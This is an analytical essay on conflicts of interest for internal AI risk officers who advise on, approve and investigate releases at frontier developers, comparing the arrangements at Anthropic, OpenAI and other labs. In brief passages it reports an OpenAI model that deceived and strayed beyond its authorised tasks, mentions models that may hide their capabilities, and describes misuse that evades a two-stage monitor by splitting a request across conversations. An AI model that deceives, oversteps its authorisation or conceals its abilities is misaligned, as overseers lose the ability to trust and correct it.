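# Conflicts of interest when one person both advises on and polices AI risk inside a company

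## What an internal AI risk officer does and where the duties collide

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53 applies the term to any entity that has trained, or begun to train, a model using very large amounts of computing power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Large developers must also write, carry out and publish a "frontier AI framework", according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. Such a document is more commonly called a safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

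Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), an early policy for managing AI risk, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company defined capability levels, attached safeguards to each, and promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. It also promised to appoint someone to oversee these commitments.

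An internal AI risk officer, whatever the job title, is the person at a developer who is answerable for managing severe risks from its models. The role can combine many duties. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, the officer has at least six, including proposing changes to the policy, approving releases and receiving reports that someone has broken the policy.

### Advice, approval and enforcement

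Most of what a risk officer does falls under one of three duties.

An officer gives advice when they recommend something a product team is free to reject, such as having its biology filter screen every answer before the user sees it instead of a sample afterwards. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, lists other advisory tasks: drafting policies and templates, explaining how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and training staff.

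Approval means deciding whether something may go ahead. The officer reads a new model's test results and decides whether to sign off on its public release, which cannot happen without the officer's signature.

Enforcement means investigating and correcting breaches. Suppose an engineer reports that a team connected a model to the company's servers before finishing the required tests. The officer interviews the team, reads the logs and decides whether the team broke the framework. If it did, the officer orders the connection shut off.

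Advising and policing are hard to separate in practice. Some procedures require a favourable opinion from the officer before a release, which makes that opinion an approval even if the form calls it something else. A useful test is whether the other side can ignore the officer without consequence. If it can, the officer was giving advice. Interpreting the framework can also involve both duties. An officer who explains a vague clause to a team is advising, but the same reading may later decide whether that team committed a breach.

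### What counts as a conflict of interest

In *Commentary On Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board*, the philosopher Michael Davis says a person has a conflict of interest when they exercise judgement on another's behalf and have "some special connection, commitment, or other interest" that makes a correct judgement less likely. The legal and governance chapter *Conflict of Interest* applies a one-line version of this definition beyond the professions, to tribunals, public agencies, company directors and people who make medical decisions for patients who cannot make their own.

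Medicine has a similar definition. The National Academies' *Conflict of Interest*, a 2009 American report that draws on the political theorist Dennis Thompson, defines a conflict as a set of circumstances creating a risk that a "secondary interest" will unduly influence judgement about a "primary interest". The primary interest comes from the job. For a risk officer, it is sound judgement about severe risk, on which colleagues, the board and the public rely. The secondary interest may be money, reputation, friendship or some other duty, and it is usually legitimate in itself, as ambition and loyalty to a team are.

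Under both definitions, a conflict of interest depends on a person's situation rather than their conduct. A judge who hears an appeal against their own ruling has a conflict from the start, even if they go on to decide the appeal correctly. The main worry is unreliable judgement, more than corruption. A conflicting interest can affect how much weight a fact seems to deserve without the person noticing, so a sincere resolve to be fair does not remove its influence. How strong that influence is, and in whom, is a question for experiments. CEBE's *Conflict of Interest*, an encyclopedia entry on business ethics, likewise states that being in a conflict is not unethical, though failing to do the right thing about it can be. Its standard advice is to avoid conflicts where possible, disclose the ones that remain, and step out of the decision if possible.

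The advice to remove or disclose a conflicting interest suits financial conflicts better than conflicts between duties. A risk officer who owns shares in the developer gains when a release raises the share price, but the officer can sell or disclose the shares without changing the job. When one part of the job biases another, the officer can remove the conflict only by giving up some of the work. Disclosure also does little, since everyone in the company already knows who signed the release.

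Some writers on research ethics would reserve the term "conflict of interest" for money. They argue that everyone has beliefs, past experience and intellectual commitments, and that pursuing these draws attention away from payments, which do widespread damage and are easier to verify. This objection is reasonable for vague interests such as "favours a certain theory", but much weaker for a risk officer's earlier decisions. A signed approval is as easy to verify as a payment because it has a date and a name on it, and anyone can check whether a later complaint concerns the same decision.

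### The three lines model

Companies in banking and many other industries divide up risk work using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains. The first line is the people who make and deliver the product and are responsible for its risks; at a frontier AI developer, these are the researchers and engineers who build and ship models. The second line is specialists, such as risk managers and compliance staff, who support the first line and also monitor and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and answers to the board of directors instead of management. The IIA kept this structure in the revised version it published in July 2026. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries in which 75% said their organisation followed the model. But Schuett could find no high-quality study of whether it reduces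 risk, and in 2023 saw no public sign that the large technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted it.

Approval, advice and enforcement correspond poorly to the first, second and third lines, so the lines alone do not settle who may do what.

Advice comes closest to being purely second-line work, since the second line supports the first. But internal auditors advise too, and the IIA describes their output as assurance and advice. Schuett places compliance teams in the second line while they only write opinions, but in the first once they are responsible for ensuring compliance. By the same reasoning, a risk officer who approves releases takes on a first-line role, while still advising and challenging from the second line at other times. In the 2020 version of its model, the IIA accepts that one person may have responsibilities in both lines. It adds that second-line roles are "never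 fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines.

Enforcement duties can fall in two different lines. Monitoring whether teams follow the rules is second-line work, but a footnote to the 2020 text lists investigation and remediation as roles that some organisations place in the third line, inside internal audit or beside it. The Chartered IIA's *Explained*, a guide to that version, adds that internal audit should then give assurance that such a role is truly independent of management. An officer who approves releases could not meet that condition. Remediation also fits awkwardly in the third line, because ordering a team to fix something is a management decision, and auditors are not meant to make those.

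The 2026 wording gives little extra help. It defines the second line as providing "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the risk-management commentator Norman Marks objects that this describes half the company. He asks whether information security sits in both lines, since it runs controls and also advises on them, and he doubts that the model changes any decision a board would make. That goes a bit far, because the model has one firm rule that bears directly on risk officers. Under the 2020 text, internal auditors decline to give assurance on any activity they are, or recently were, responsible for.

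This rule prevents self-review, which means judging work that one advised on, designed or approved. The Society for Corporate Governance, a body of corporate secretaries and company lawyers, warned in its *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026) that letting internal audit take on second-line work may bring self-review and unclear roles, and asked the IIA not to present such overlaps as normal. The IIA's final text calls for safeguards when a head of audit takes on such work. The rule and the safeguards protect the auditor's independence, but a risk officer is not an auditor and can advise, approve and investigate without breaking any rule of the model.

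### March, June and August: an invented example

The following case is invented. The developer, the officer and the figures do not exist, though the technology is ordinary enough.

In March a developer is building a system to catch people who misuse its next model. A small model scans finished conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model, which alerts a human reviewer. (Anthropic (2026) lists a similar two-stage design among safeguards it was planning in October 2024.) Testers stage 200 attempts at misuse and the system catches 188. In each of the twelve it misses, the tester spread one dangerous request over several conversations that were harmless when read alone. The risk officer studies the results and advises that the system is adequate, reasoning that splitting a request takes patience and that the engineers can close the gap later in the year.

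In June the model is ready and the gap is still open. The company's risk assessment describes the remaining danger of misuse as acceptable, mainly because of the monitoring system, and the officer approves the release.

In August, a colleague reviewing old conversations finds that a user obtained detailed laboratory instructions in pieces over nine days without setting off an alert. The colleague files a complaint saying that the developer's framework requires safeguards that work against known methods of misuse, and that the company had known about this method since March. Under the company's procedure, complaints about the framework go to the risk officer.

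Upholding the complaint would be hard for the officer. They would have to find that the March advice was wrong, or at least that someone should have revisited it, and that the June approval relied on a safeguard with a known hole. They would then have to tell the chief executive that the company must restrict a model customers are already paying for. Other approvals that relied on the same system would be reopened. Product managers would remember the episode the next time the officer tried to delay a release. The officer might also be blamed, because they had read the test results containing the twelve failures.

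The officer could dismiss it in one paragraph, arguing that the March memo recorded the gap openly, so the company had accepted a limitation and breached nothing; that the framework requires reasonable effectiveness, and 94% is reasonable; or that a single user proves little. All of these arguments are plausible, and one may well be right, since the officer knows the system better than almost anyone. If the dismissal is wrong, most of the harm will come later and fall on people other than the officer.

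This can go badly even if the officer is honest. Even a correct dismissal has little value, because the colleague cannot tell it from a self-serving one. The officer could also be biased the other way and uphold a weak complaint because they are anxious to look impartial. Davis would call a conflict merely apparent if the person could show, on request, that the troubling connection did not exist. This officer cannot, because the connection is on file in the March memo and the June signature.

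If the August complaint had instead been that a sales team secretly switched off monitoring for a large customer, the same officer could have investigated it with little difficulty, because upholding it would not have called the advice or the approval into question. Whether there is a conflict depends on whether the complaint involves something the officer did.

### The three pairs

Three duties make three possible pairs, and what is suspect differs from one to the next.

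An officer who advises on a project and later decides whether to approve it must judge their own advice. The company loses a second opinion when one is most useful, and doubts the officer settled while advising may never come up again. But nothing has gone wrong yet at the approval stage, so a mistake is still easy to correct without accusing anyone.

Combining approval with enforcement looks worse. By August the release has happened, there may be a victim, and a finding of breach would count against the investigator, who approved the release. Before making any finding, the officer also decides whether the complaint counts as one, which logs to pull, and how long to take.

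The conflict between advising and enforcing is easier to overlook because an officer with these two duties doesn't sign anything. If a team follows the officer's advice and ends up in breach, the officer must either blame the team for following it or admit that the advice was bad. The duties also conflict when the officer isn't reviewing their own advice. Advisers depend on people telling them about problems early, and a team may say less to an adviser who can also investigate it.

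These conflicts don't mean that every duty needs its own person. The officer who advised in March understood the twelve failures, and a newcomer in June or August would have to learn about them from scratch. Schuett advises against splitting ultimate responsibility for AI risk between executives, because this can dilute it, and cites Davies and Zhivitskaya's (2018) complaint about the three lines model that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Combining duties and separating them both have drawbacks. Which of these pairs can one person credibly hold, so that colleagues, the board and the public could rely on the outcome without first knowing how honest the officer is?

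## Who advises, approves and investigates at frontier AI developers

Anthropic gives the duties of advising, approving and investigating to one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI divides the work among an internal group that makes recommendations, company leaders who decide, and a committee of directors that can intervene. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have published less about who does what, especially who investigates when something goes wrong.

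### The RSO's six duties

Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, then revised it four times between April and July without changing the duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, lists the same six duties, and Anthropic adds that the list is not complete.

Proposing updates to the policy is advice, since the board of directors decides whether to adopt them, but it is influential because the RSO and the chief executive bring changes to the board. Reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy could be advice or approval, because the policy does not specify whether an objection from the RSO would stop a deal, such as one to offer Claude through another company. Signing off on decisions to develop or deploy a model is clearly approval.

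Receiving and addressing reports of policy violations is enforcement. Staff can instead take them to another executive, an option that Anthropic's summary of the policy's May 2025 version did not include.

The RSO's remaining two duties combine enforcement with management. The RSO checks how teams carry out the policy and also makes sure they have enough money and staff to do it. If a monitoring system failed because too few engineers worked on it, the complaint could go to the same officer who was supposed to make sure there were enough.

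The RSO also interprets the policy, and several important rules depend on vague terms. For instance, Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk assessment whenever the assessment covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that outsiders could not judge the assessment. A model is highly capable if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic revised that threshold in April and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". An RSO who reads the threshold narrowly when approving a model would have to defend or abandon that reading if a colleague later complained. Deciding whether the assessment leaves out too much depends less on one person, since the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the company's outside trustees can each declare that it does.

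The policy does not specify who appoints the RSO, who can dismiss them, or what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree about a model.

Anthropic published one check of its own compliance in October 2024, after the policy's first year. It had finished a round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter deadline led to rushed work. It did not say who carried out the review.

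The company missed an internal deadline by three days, found the breach itself, decided that it was harmless and relaxed the rule by lengthening the interval. Few companies would volunteer such a breach, and the longer interval may well have been an improvement, but an outsider could check very little of the company's reasoning.

### Who approves a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the dangers of its models, describes the safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Specialists inside the company write a draft, which colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders then criticise. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who jointly decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing or releasing models.

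In February, under version 3.0, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would criticize the report. Version 3.4 drops the word "separate" and says the company will "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which it may use to improve the report. Anthropic describes the April revision, which dealt with internal feedback, as mostly clarification. The wording no longer rules out a reviewer who helped write the draft, though the practice may not have changed.

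After approving a report, the chief executive and the RSO send it, with their decision and the feedback, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so both bodies ordinarily learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. The Trust is a body of outside trustees who are meant to have no financial stake in the company. It generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering.

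The board and the Trust must both approve a report themselves if "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' models are dangerous anyway, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Suppose Anthropic found that its model gave real help to someone making a pathogen, but that a rival's model, free to download, gave nearly as much. Anthropic might argue that withholding its own model would protect hardly anyone. A company in a competitive industry can nearly always make this argument, so it makes sense to require a second opinion before relying on it.

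The rule's weak point is its trigger, because the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major role, and it leaves judgement calls about interpretation to the RSO. The two executives whose authority the rule limits therefore have a large say in when it applies.

Version 3.2, from April 2026, lets the Trust request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report and gives it regular briefings. The company also now needs the Trust's approval for the outside reviewers, whereas before it only had to consult the Trust. These powers help the trustees find out whether a risk assessment is sound, but none of them lets the Trust block an ordinary release.

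Risk Reports also cover past decisions. If Anthropic began using a powerful new model internally between two reports, the next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. The chief executive and the RSO approve that discussion as well. If the RSO approved the original decision, this is self-review, and it happens under the policy's normal procedure even if no one has complained.

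Fewer Anthropic employees can now check the complete report for mistakes. Until July, the company promised to show it to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show it to at least 200 employees, and other staff with regular clearance get a version with a few redactions. Anthropic says some information relevant to the risk is too sensitive to circulate widely in a fast-growing workforce. That is plausible, and 200 readers is still a lot, but the policy does not specify how Anthropic chooses them.

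### The founders who have held the post

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, was the first RSO. When Anthropic announced version 2.0 of the policy in October 2024, it said Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, would take over. The policy does not name the RSO, so its change log would not show a later replacement. Kaplan was still chief science officer when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026.

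Dual-hatting means holding a control post together with another senior post. A chief science officer has a professional interest in models being capable and fit to release. Finding that a model is too dangerous may also mean criticizing research that the officer led or encouraged.

Kaplan also has a financial interest in the company. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put his holding at 242,351,170 shares and options, about 1.4% of the company, based on the prospectus. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) valued each founder's remaining stake at about $20 billion the day after trading began. A 1% move in the share price therefore changes the paper value of each stake by about $200 million. The founders have pledged to give away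 80% of their equity, but the pledge is not legally binding, and each founder's remaining 20% would still be worth about $4 billion.

Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company or a family, romantic or household tie to anyone who works there. It sets no such conditions for the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who helps decide whether those reports are adequate.

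Selling the shares would not remove the whole interest. The founders jointly own a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Gerut (2026) explains in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that each founder has one vote in that company, and that they can keep control even after giving their wealth away. Mowshowitz (2026), an AI commentator, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, an RSO who is also a founder shares control over the people who are supposed to supervise the RSO.

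A founder is hard to intimidate, which is an advantage in the role. Anthropic pays its founders equally, so a chief executive could not easily cut the pay of one who refused to sign. A founder with $20 billion also does not need the job, while a newly hired risk manager might. Choosing an RSO may mean trading one kind of independence for another, because a founder is less exposed to pressure from the chief executive than an outsider but more attached to the company's success.

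The prospectus is little help in judging how this works in practice. Gerut notes that Anthropic counts only two of the founders, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, as executive officers, so the other five do not appear in its pay tables. Daniela Amodei also chairs the board, which receives the reports that Dario Amodei approves as chief executive.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's policy is the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from different parts of the company examines the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can accept or reject the recommendation and decides whether to deploy the model. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

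This arrangement separates advice from approval more clearly than Anthropic's does. If the group recommends delay and the leadership releases the model anyway, the group's written recommendation is still on file. At Anthropic, the RSO is one of the two people who decide, so a disagreement between them might leave no comparable record.

OpenAI's version is also weaker than Anthropic's in that its advisers cannot stop anything. The leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can overrule them. Unless the directors back the group, the leadership can ignore it without consequence, so its role is only advisory.

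The directors' committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation. In agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company kept the committee inside the nonprofit and confirmed that the committee could halt a model's release even if the model met OpenAI's own thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. This gives the committee formal independence that the Safety Advisory Group lacks, although its part-time directors depend on the company's staff to tell them about problems that might justify halting a release.

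OpenAI's framework is vaguest about enforcement. Employees can report a suspected breach through the company's general policy on raising concerns, and OpenAI promises to investigate and correct breaches. The framework does not specify who investigates, so it is unclear whether the investigator might also have served on the Safety Advisory Group.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, when a model reaches a warning threshold, one or more of three internal councils review and approve the plan for dealing with it. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, also periodically reviews how the company is carrying out the framework. Sharing decisions among several people makes it harder for one person's attachment to an earlier decision to determine a later one. But if the AGI Safety Council approves a plan and later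 reviews how the framework is working, it is partly reviewing its own work.

Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, research and product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. A leadership team then asks for more testing, demands better safeguards or approves the release. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published the same month, executive officers or their delegates make decisions on models with serious dangerous capabilities, and employees with concerns are directed to the company's existing reporting channels.

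In its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework*, xAI said it intended to appoint "risk owners", each responsible for one area such as cyberattacks or loss of control. This resembles the first line of the three lines model, in which the person who manages a risk is also accountable for it. The framework names no separate approver.

The table compares the six arrangements. "Not named" means that the framework does not assign the duty to an identifiable person or body. The company may not have decided who holds the duty, or may not have published its decision. Companies often revise these frameworks, so any of the 2025 versions may have changed.

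| Developer and text | Who advises | Who approves | Who investigates | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal specialists on risk; RSO and chief executive on policy changes | Chief executive and RSO; also the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | RSO receives and addresses reports; staff may go to another executive | Not named in the policy; the board has its usual authority over executives |
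| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | Not named | The board and its Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not named | One or more of three internal councils | Not named for complaints; AGI Safety Council reviews implementation | Not named |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Not named | Not named |
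| Microsoft, February 2025 | Not named | Executive officers or their delegates | Not named; existing reporting channels | Not named |
| xAI, August 2025 | Risk owners for each area | Not named | Not named | Not named |

The investigation column has the most gaps. Developers have given much more thought, at least in public, to who should release a model than to who should investigate whether the release broke the rules. Anthropic looks worst partly because it has documented more. Another company's unnamed investigator could have the same conflict without anyone outside knowing.

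### Two decisions to hold back

In autumn 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held back a powerful model, or at least delayed one.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the release, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

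Jain explained the decision but did not necessarily make it. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation and the leadership would have decided. The public account does not show whether the group asked for the delay, whether anyone senior resisted, or whether the directors' committee had to step in.

Anthropic's decision came on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. Reports differ on what the company paused. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Anthropic was delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Unlike a delay in training, which postpones the model itself, a pause in releases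 lets a company keep training stronger models and using them internally.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the reasons for the delay. Dario Amodei announced the delay in an essay and said the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights, the learned settings that make up the model, harder to steal. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders.

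Nolan does not report who made the decision, or whether the RSO, the board or the Trust took part. The policy may not have required a formal finding from any of them. Since version 3.1, it has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause even when its commitments do not require it to, so the chief executive could have ordered the delay as an ordinary business decision.

Both cases suggest that a developer will sometimes hold back a product while rivals press ahead. In October, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as meaning that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic slowed down on its own, though only for six weeks. Amodei also lists the earlier delay of a model called Mythos among the choices that cost the company money.

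Announced delays are much weaker evidence that an internal risk officer can stop a release, because a cautious chief executive could also be responsible for them. At Anthropic, the chief executive announced the delay and presumably wanted it. An officer's authority is tested when the chief executive wants to go ahead and the officer refuses. If the officer loses, the public sees an ordinary product launch, and if the officer wins, the public may see nothing, or a delay that the company attributes to its high standards.

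The costs are also hard to judge. According to Nolan, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. On a stake of $20 billion, that is a gain of about $1.4 billion for each founder. The gain does not make the decision insincere, and nobody could have relied on it, but the people deciding did not visibly lose money by being careful. Anthropic was also under outside pressure, as more than 100 people had protested at its headquarters on the day of its market debut and several safety researchers had publicly broken with it.

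Both companies were deciding about a future model, so they could present caution as responsible leadership, and neither case involved a breach. Upholding the August complaint would have meant admitting a mistake, and the autumn's events offer no evidence of how a developer would handle that.

### Why companies keep the decisions at the top

The companies have reasons for leaving approval with senior technical people instead of, say, a compliance department.

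Tests do not settle whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Whoever makes such a judgement needs to know how the developers trained the model, what the tests tend to miss and whether the model might be hiding what it can do. Few people know all this, and most of them helped to build the model or one like it.

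Seniority also helps a risk officer get things done. A junior officer could only ask for 100 people to be moved off the teams that build models, because that decision belongs to someone near the top of the company. Anthropic makes the RSO responsible for allocating sufficient resources, and acknowledges that safety goals can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. An officer with no power over budgets might be independent but still unable to get a monitoring system fixed.

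Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic for giving up its earlier promise to slow down or stop whenever it could not show that the risks were low enough. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended the change in October 2026 as necessary for flexibility. In version 3.4 Anthropic argues similarly that a fixed list of required controls for future models proved too rigid, and prefers to ask what kind of argument would show that a model is safe. This is a reasonable response to a technology that changes every few months, but it gives more power to whoever judges the argument. Without a fixed list, a colleague who objects can't simply point to a missing control and has to persuade the officer that the officer's own judgement was poor.

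Amodei (2026) offers a more ambitious reason for leaders to make the decisions about risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. A careful company at the frontier can show that safe practices are possible and push competitors to copy them, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". On this view, decisions about risk belong with the leaders because the company exists to make them well.

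But the argument also gives whoever decides on a release a respectable reason to approve it. Amodei writes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A leader who believes this may think a delay hurts safety as well as revenue, because it weakens the company's influence on the rest of the field. That belief could bias a judgement as much as shares do, and it is harder to deal with, because the officer cannot simply sell it, as they could shares, and would have no reason to feel guilty about it.

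These reasons all concern approval and, to some extent, advice. They are much weaker reasons for having the same person handle complaints. An investigator needs access to technical knowledge, but can get it by questioning the officer who made the decision, as accident investigators question pilots. Finding out what happened in March and June also doesn't require the authority to move 100 engineers.

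## How people judge work they advised on themselves

Researchers have studied self-review among auditors, bankers and laboratory volunteers. None of them studied AI risk officers, so applying their findings to that job is extrapolation.

### How advice becomes a position to defend

Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company chooses and pays them. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that few auditors are corrupt but many are biased without knowing it. They call the process "moral seduction" because the pressure to slant a conclusion builds up too gradually for the auditor to notice.

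The problem starts when people commit to a stated view. Moore and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how scandals such as Enron's may develop. An auditor lets a client use an accounting practice at the edge of the rules. The next year the client goes slightly past the edge, and the auditor says nothing because objecting would mean explaining why last year's version was acceptable. In the third year the auditor endorses a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are both covering it up.

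Commitment then affects how people search for evidence. People who want a particular conclusion focus on whatever supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically. In the August complaint, the risk officer might accept at a glance a log in which the monitoring system worked, then spend a week looking for flaws in the log in which it failed. Checking the second log is reasonable, so the bias lies in not checking the first. Moore and colleagues cite studies in which professional auditors were as prone to such biases as anyone else.

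An adviser who admits a mistake also loses standing immediately and for certain, whereas one who keeps quiet risks a larger loss that may never come. People facing such a choice tend to gamble, which here means keeping quiet. Holding them accountable afterwards can make the problem worse, because people who must justify a past decision to a powerful audience tend to look for reasons to support it. Moore and colleagues expect better reasoning from people who answer to respected experts whose views they cannot easily guess.

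Their article is mostly theory and a review of other people's experiments, many about money or loyalty to a side rather than earlier advice. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested the claim that biased judgements are sincere. Volunteers with ties to an interested party gave biased judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, so they apparently believed what they said.

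A critic named Nelson thought this was not enough to justify reform, and argued for trusting the auditing profession and collecting more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. They may be right, but their argument is about what to do under uncertainty and doesn't establish how large the bias is.

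### Loan officers who expect a successor

The closest field evidence comes from a large multinational bank's business in Argentina. Each loan officer there recommended how much to lend to a firm and then reported every month how likely the firm was to repay, from 1 (safest) to 5. A bad rating therefore reflected on the officer's own lending advice. The bank recommended that officers stay with a firm for no more than three years, so they could anticipate a probable handover.

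In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, a working paper that became a 2010 article in the Journal of Finance, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) followed 100 officers and 1,248 firms. A firm's rating can change because the firm is in trouble or because the officer has become more candid. To tell these apart, the researchers compared each rating with those other banks gave the same firm in the same month.

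At the end of an officer's second year with a firm, firms rated 1, the safest rating, were now just as likely to default as firms rated 2, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, with a handover imminent, the gap in the likelihood of default was 28 percentage points.

The researchers checked whether something other than candour could explain this. A computer at the bank also scored each firm, using its financial statements and repayment history, and those scores showed no such pattern. The prospect of a successor was enough to make officers more accurate, even if the handover never took place. Of the relationships that lasted 34 months, 58% ended within the next three, and the officers who stayed on had become more accurate too.

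The officers had good reason to keep quiet. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed 15% fewer firms. The damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large if a successor exposed the problem instead. Newly arrived officers who reported bad news in the first six months did no damage to their careers. The pattern was stronger among officers who had arranged more lending and absent among the oldest quarter, whose reputations were presumably secure.

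This looks more like concealment than unconscious bias. The computer scores stayed equally informative throughout, which suggests that the officers kept gathering information but held back what they knew. Moore and colleagues, however, would expect many of the officers to have believed their own ratings. Concealment and unconscious bias probably both happen, and the difference matters to a company choosing a remedy. Someone who is hiding a problem will respond to the prospect of exposure, but that prospect won't make people report a problem they sincerely don't see.

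The study covers one bank and one rotation rule, and Hertzberg and colleagues say they cannot tell how officers would have behaved without the rule. Rotation can also backfire. *Costs of Job Rotation*, which uses data on individual loans, explains that when nobody can verify what an officer knew, the bank cannot tell whether to blame the officer or the successor for a bad result, and both may put in less effort. Much of what a risk officer knows cannot be verified either, such as a hunch that a test understates what a model can do. A bank also eventually learns whether a borrower repays, whereas a bad judgement about AI risk may go years without causing a visible accident.

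### New managers and old loans

Banks set money aside for loans they expect to lose money on (a provision) and write off loans they no longer expect to recover. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) tested whether managers resist doing this for loans made while they were in charge. Across 132 California banks over nine years, turnover among senior managers predicted both provisions and write-offs. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, so the pattern was not simply due to banks replacing managers after recognising bad loans.

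The old managers may have been too attached to their loans to see or admit that they had gone bad, but newcomers also have interests that can affect their judgment. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, studied 79 changes of chief executive at government-owned banks in India, where chiefs retire at a fixed age regardless of the bank's performance. New chiefs raised provisions relative to income by 8.5% in their first quarter, and the extra provisions mostly anticipated loans that later went bad. But lending also fell by about 7% during the transition year, and the banks' shares fell by 1.7% around the new chief's first results. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the newcomers were mainly protecting themselves from blame for their predecessors' loans.

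A new risk officer who investigates a predecessor's approval would be similarly tempted to judge it too harshly, since a harsh finding makes the newcomer look rigorous and does them little harm. Erring toward harshness may be safer when the danger is a biological weapon, but the engineers who are unfairly blamed will be slower to trust the next investigation.

Studies of deliberate attempts to break people's attachment to their own earlier decisions are moderately encouraging. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon's *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* studied a working organisation instead of the usual students, and found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone other than the person who made the first. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley's *Banking on commitment* (2002) found that closer monitoring and a change of decision-maker both reduced lenders' attachment to failing loans,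 but that some lenders resisted downgrading their borrowers. A developer could run into the same problem if an officer who admits a possible error automatically loses control of the case, because this gives the officer a reason not to admit it.

### Auditors who also sell advice

Accounting firms have combined advising and checking on a large scale. By 1999, according to Moore and colleagues, services other than auditing brought the major firms 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits. Researchers have argued ever since about whether this damaged the audits.

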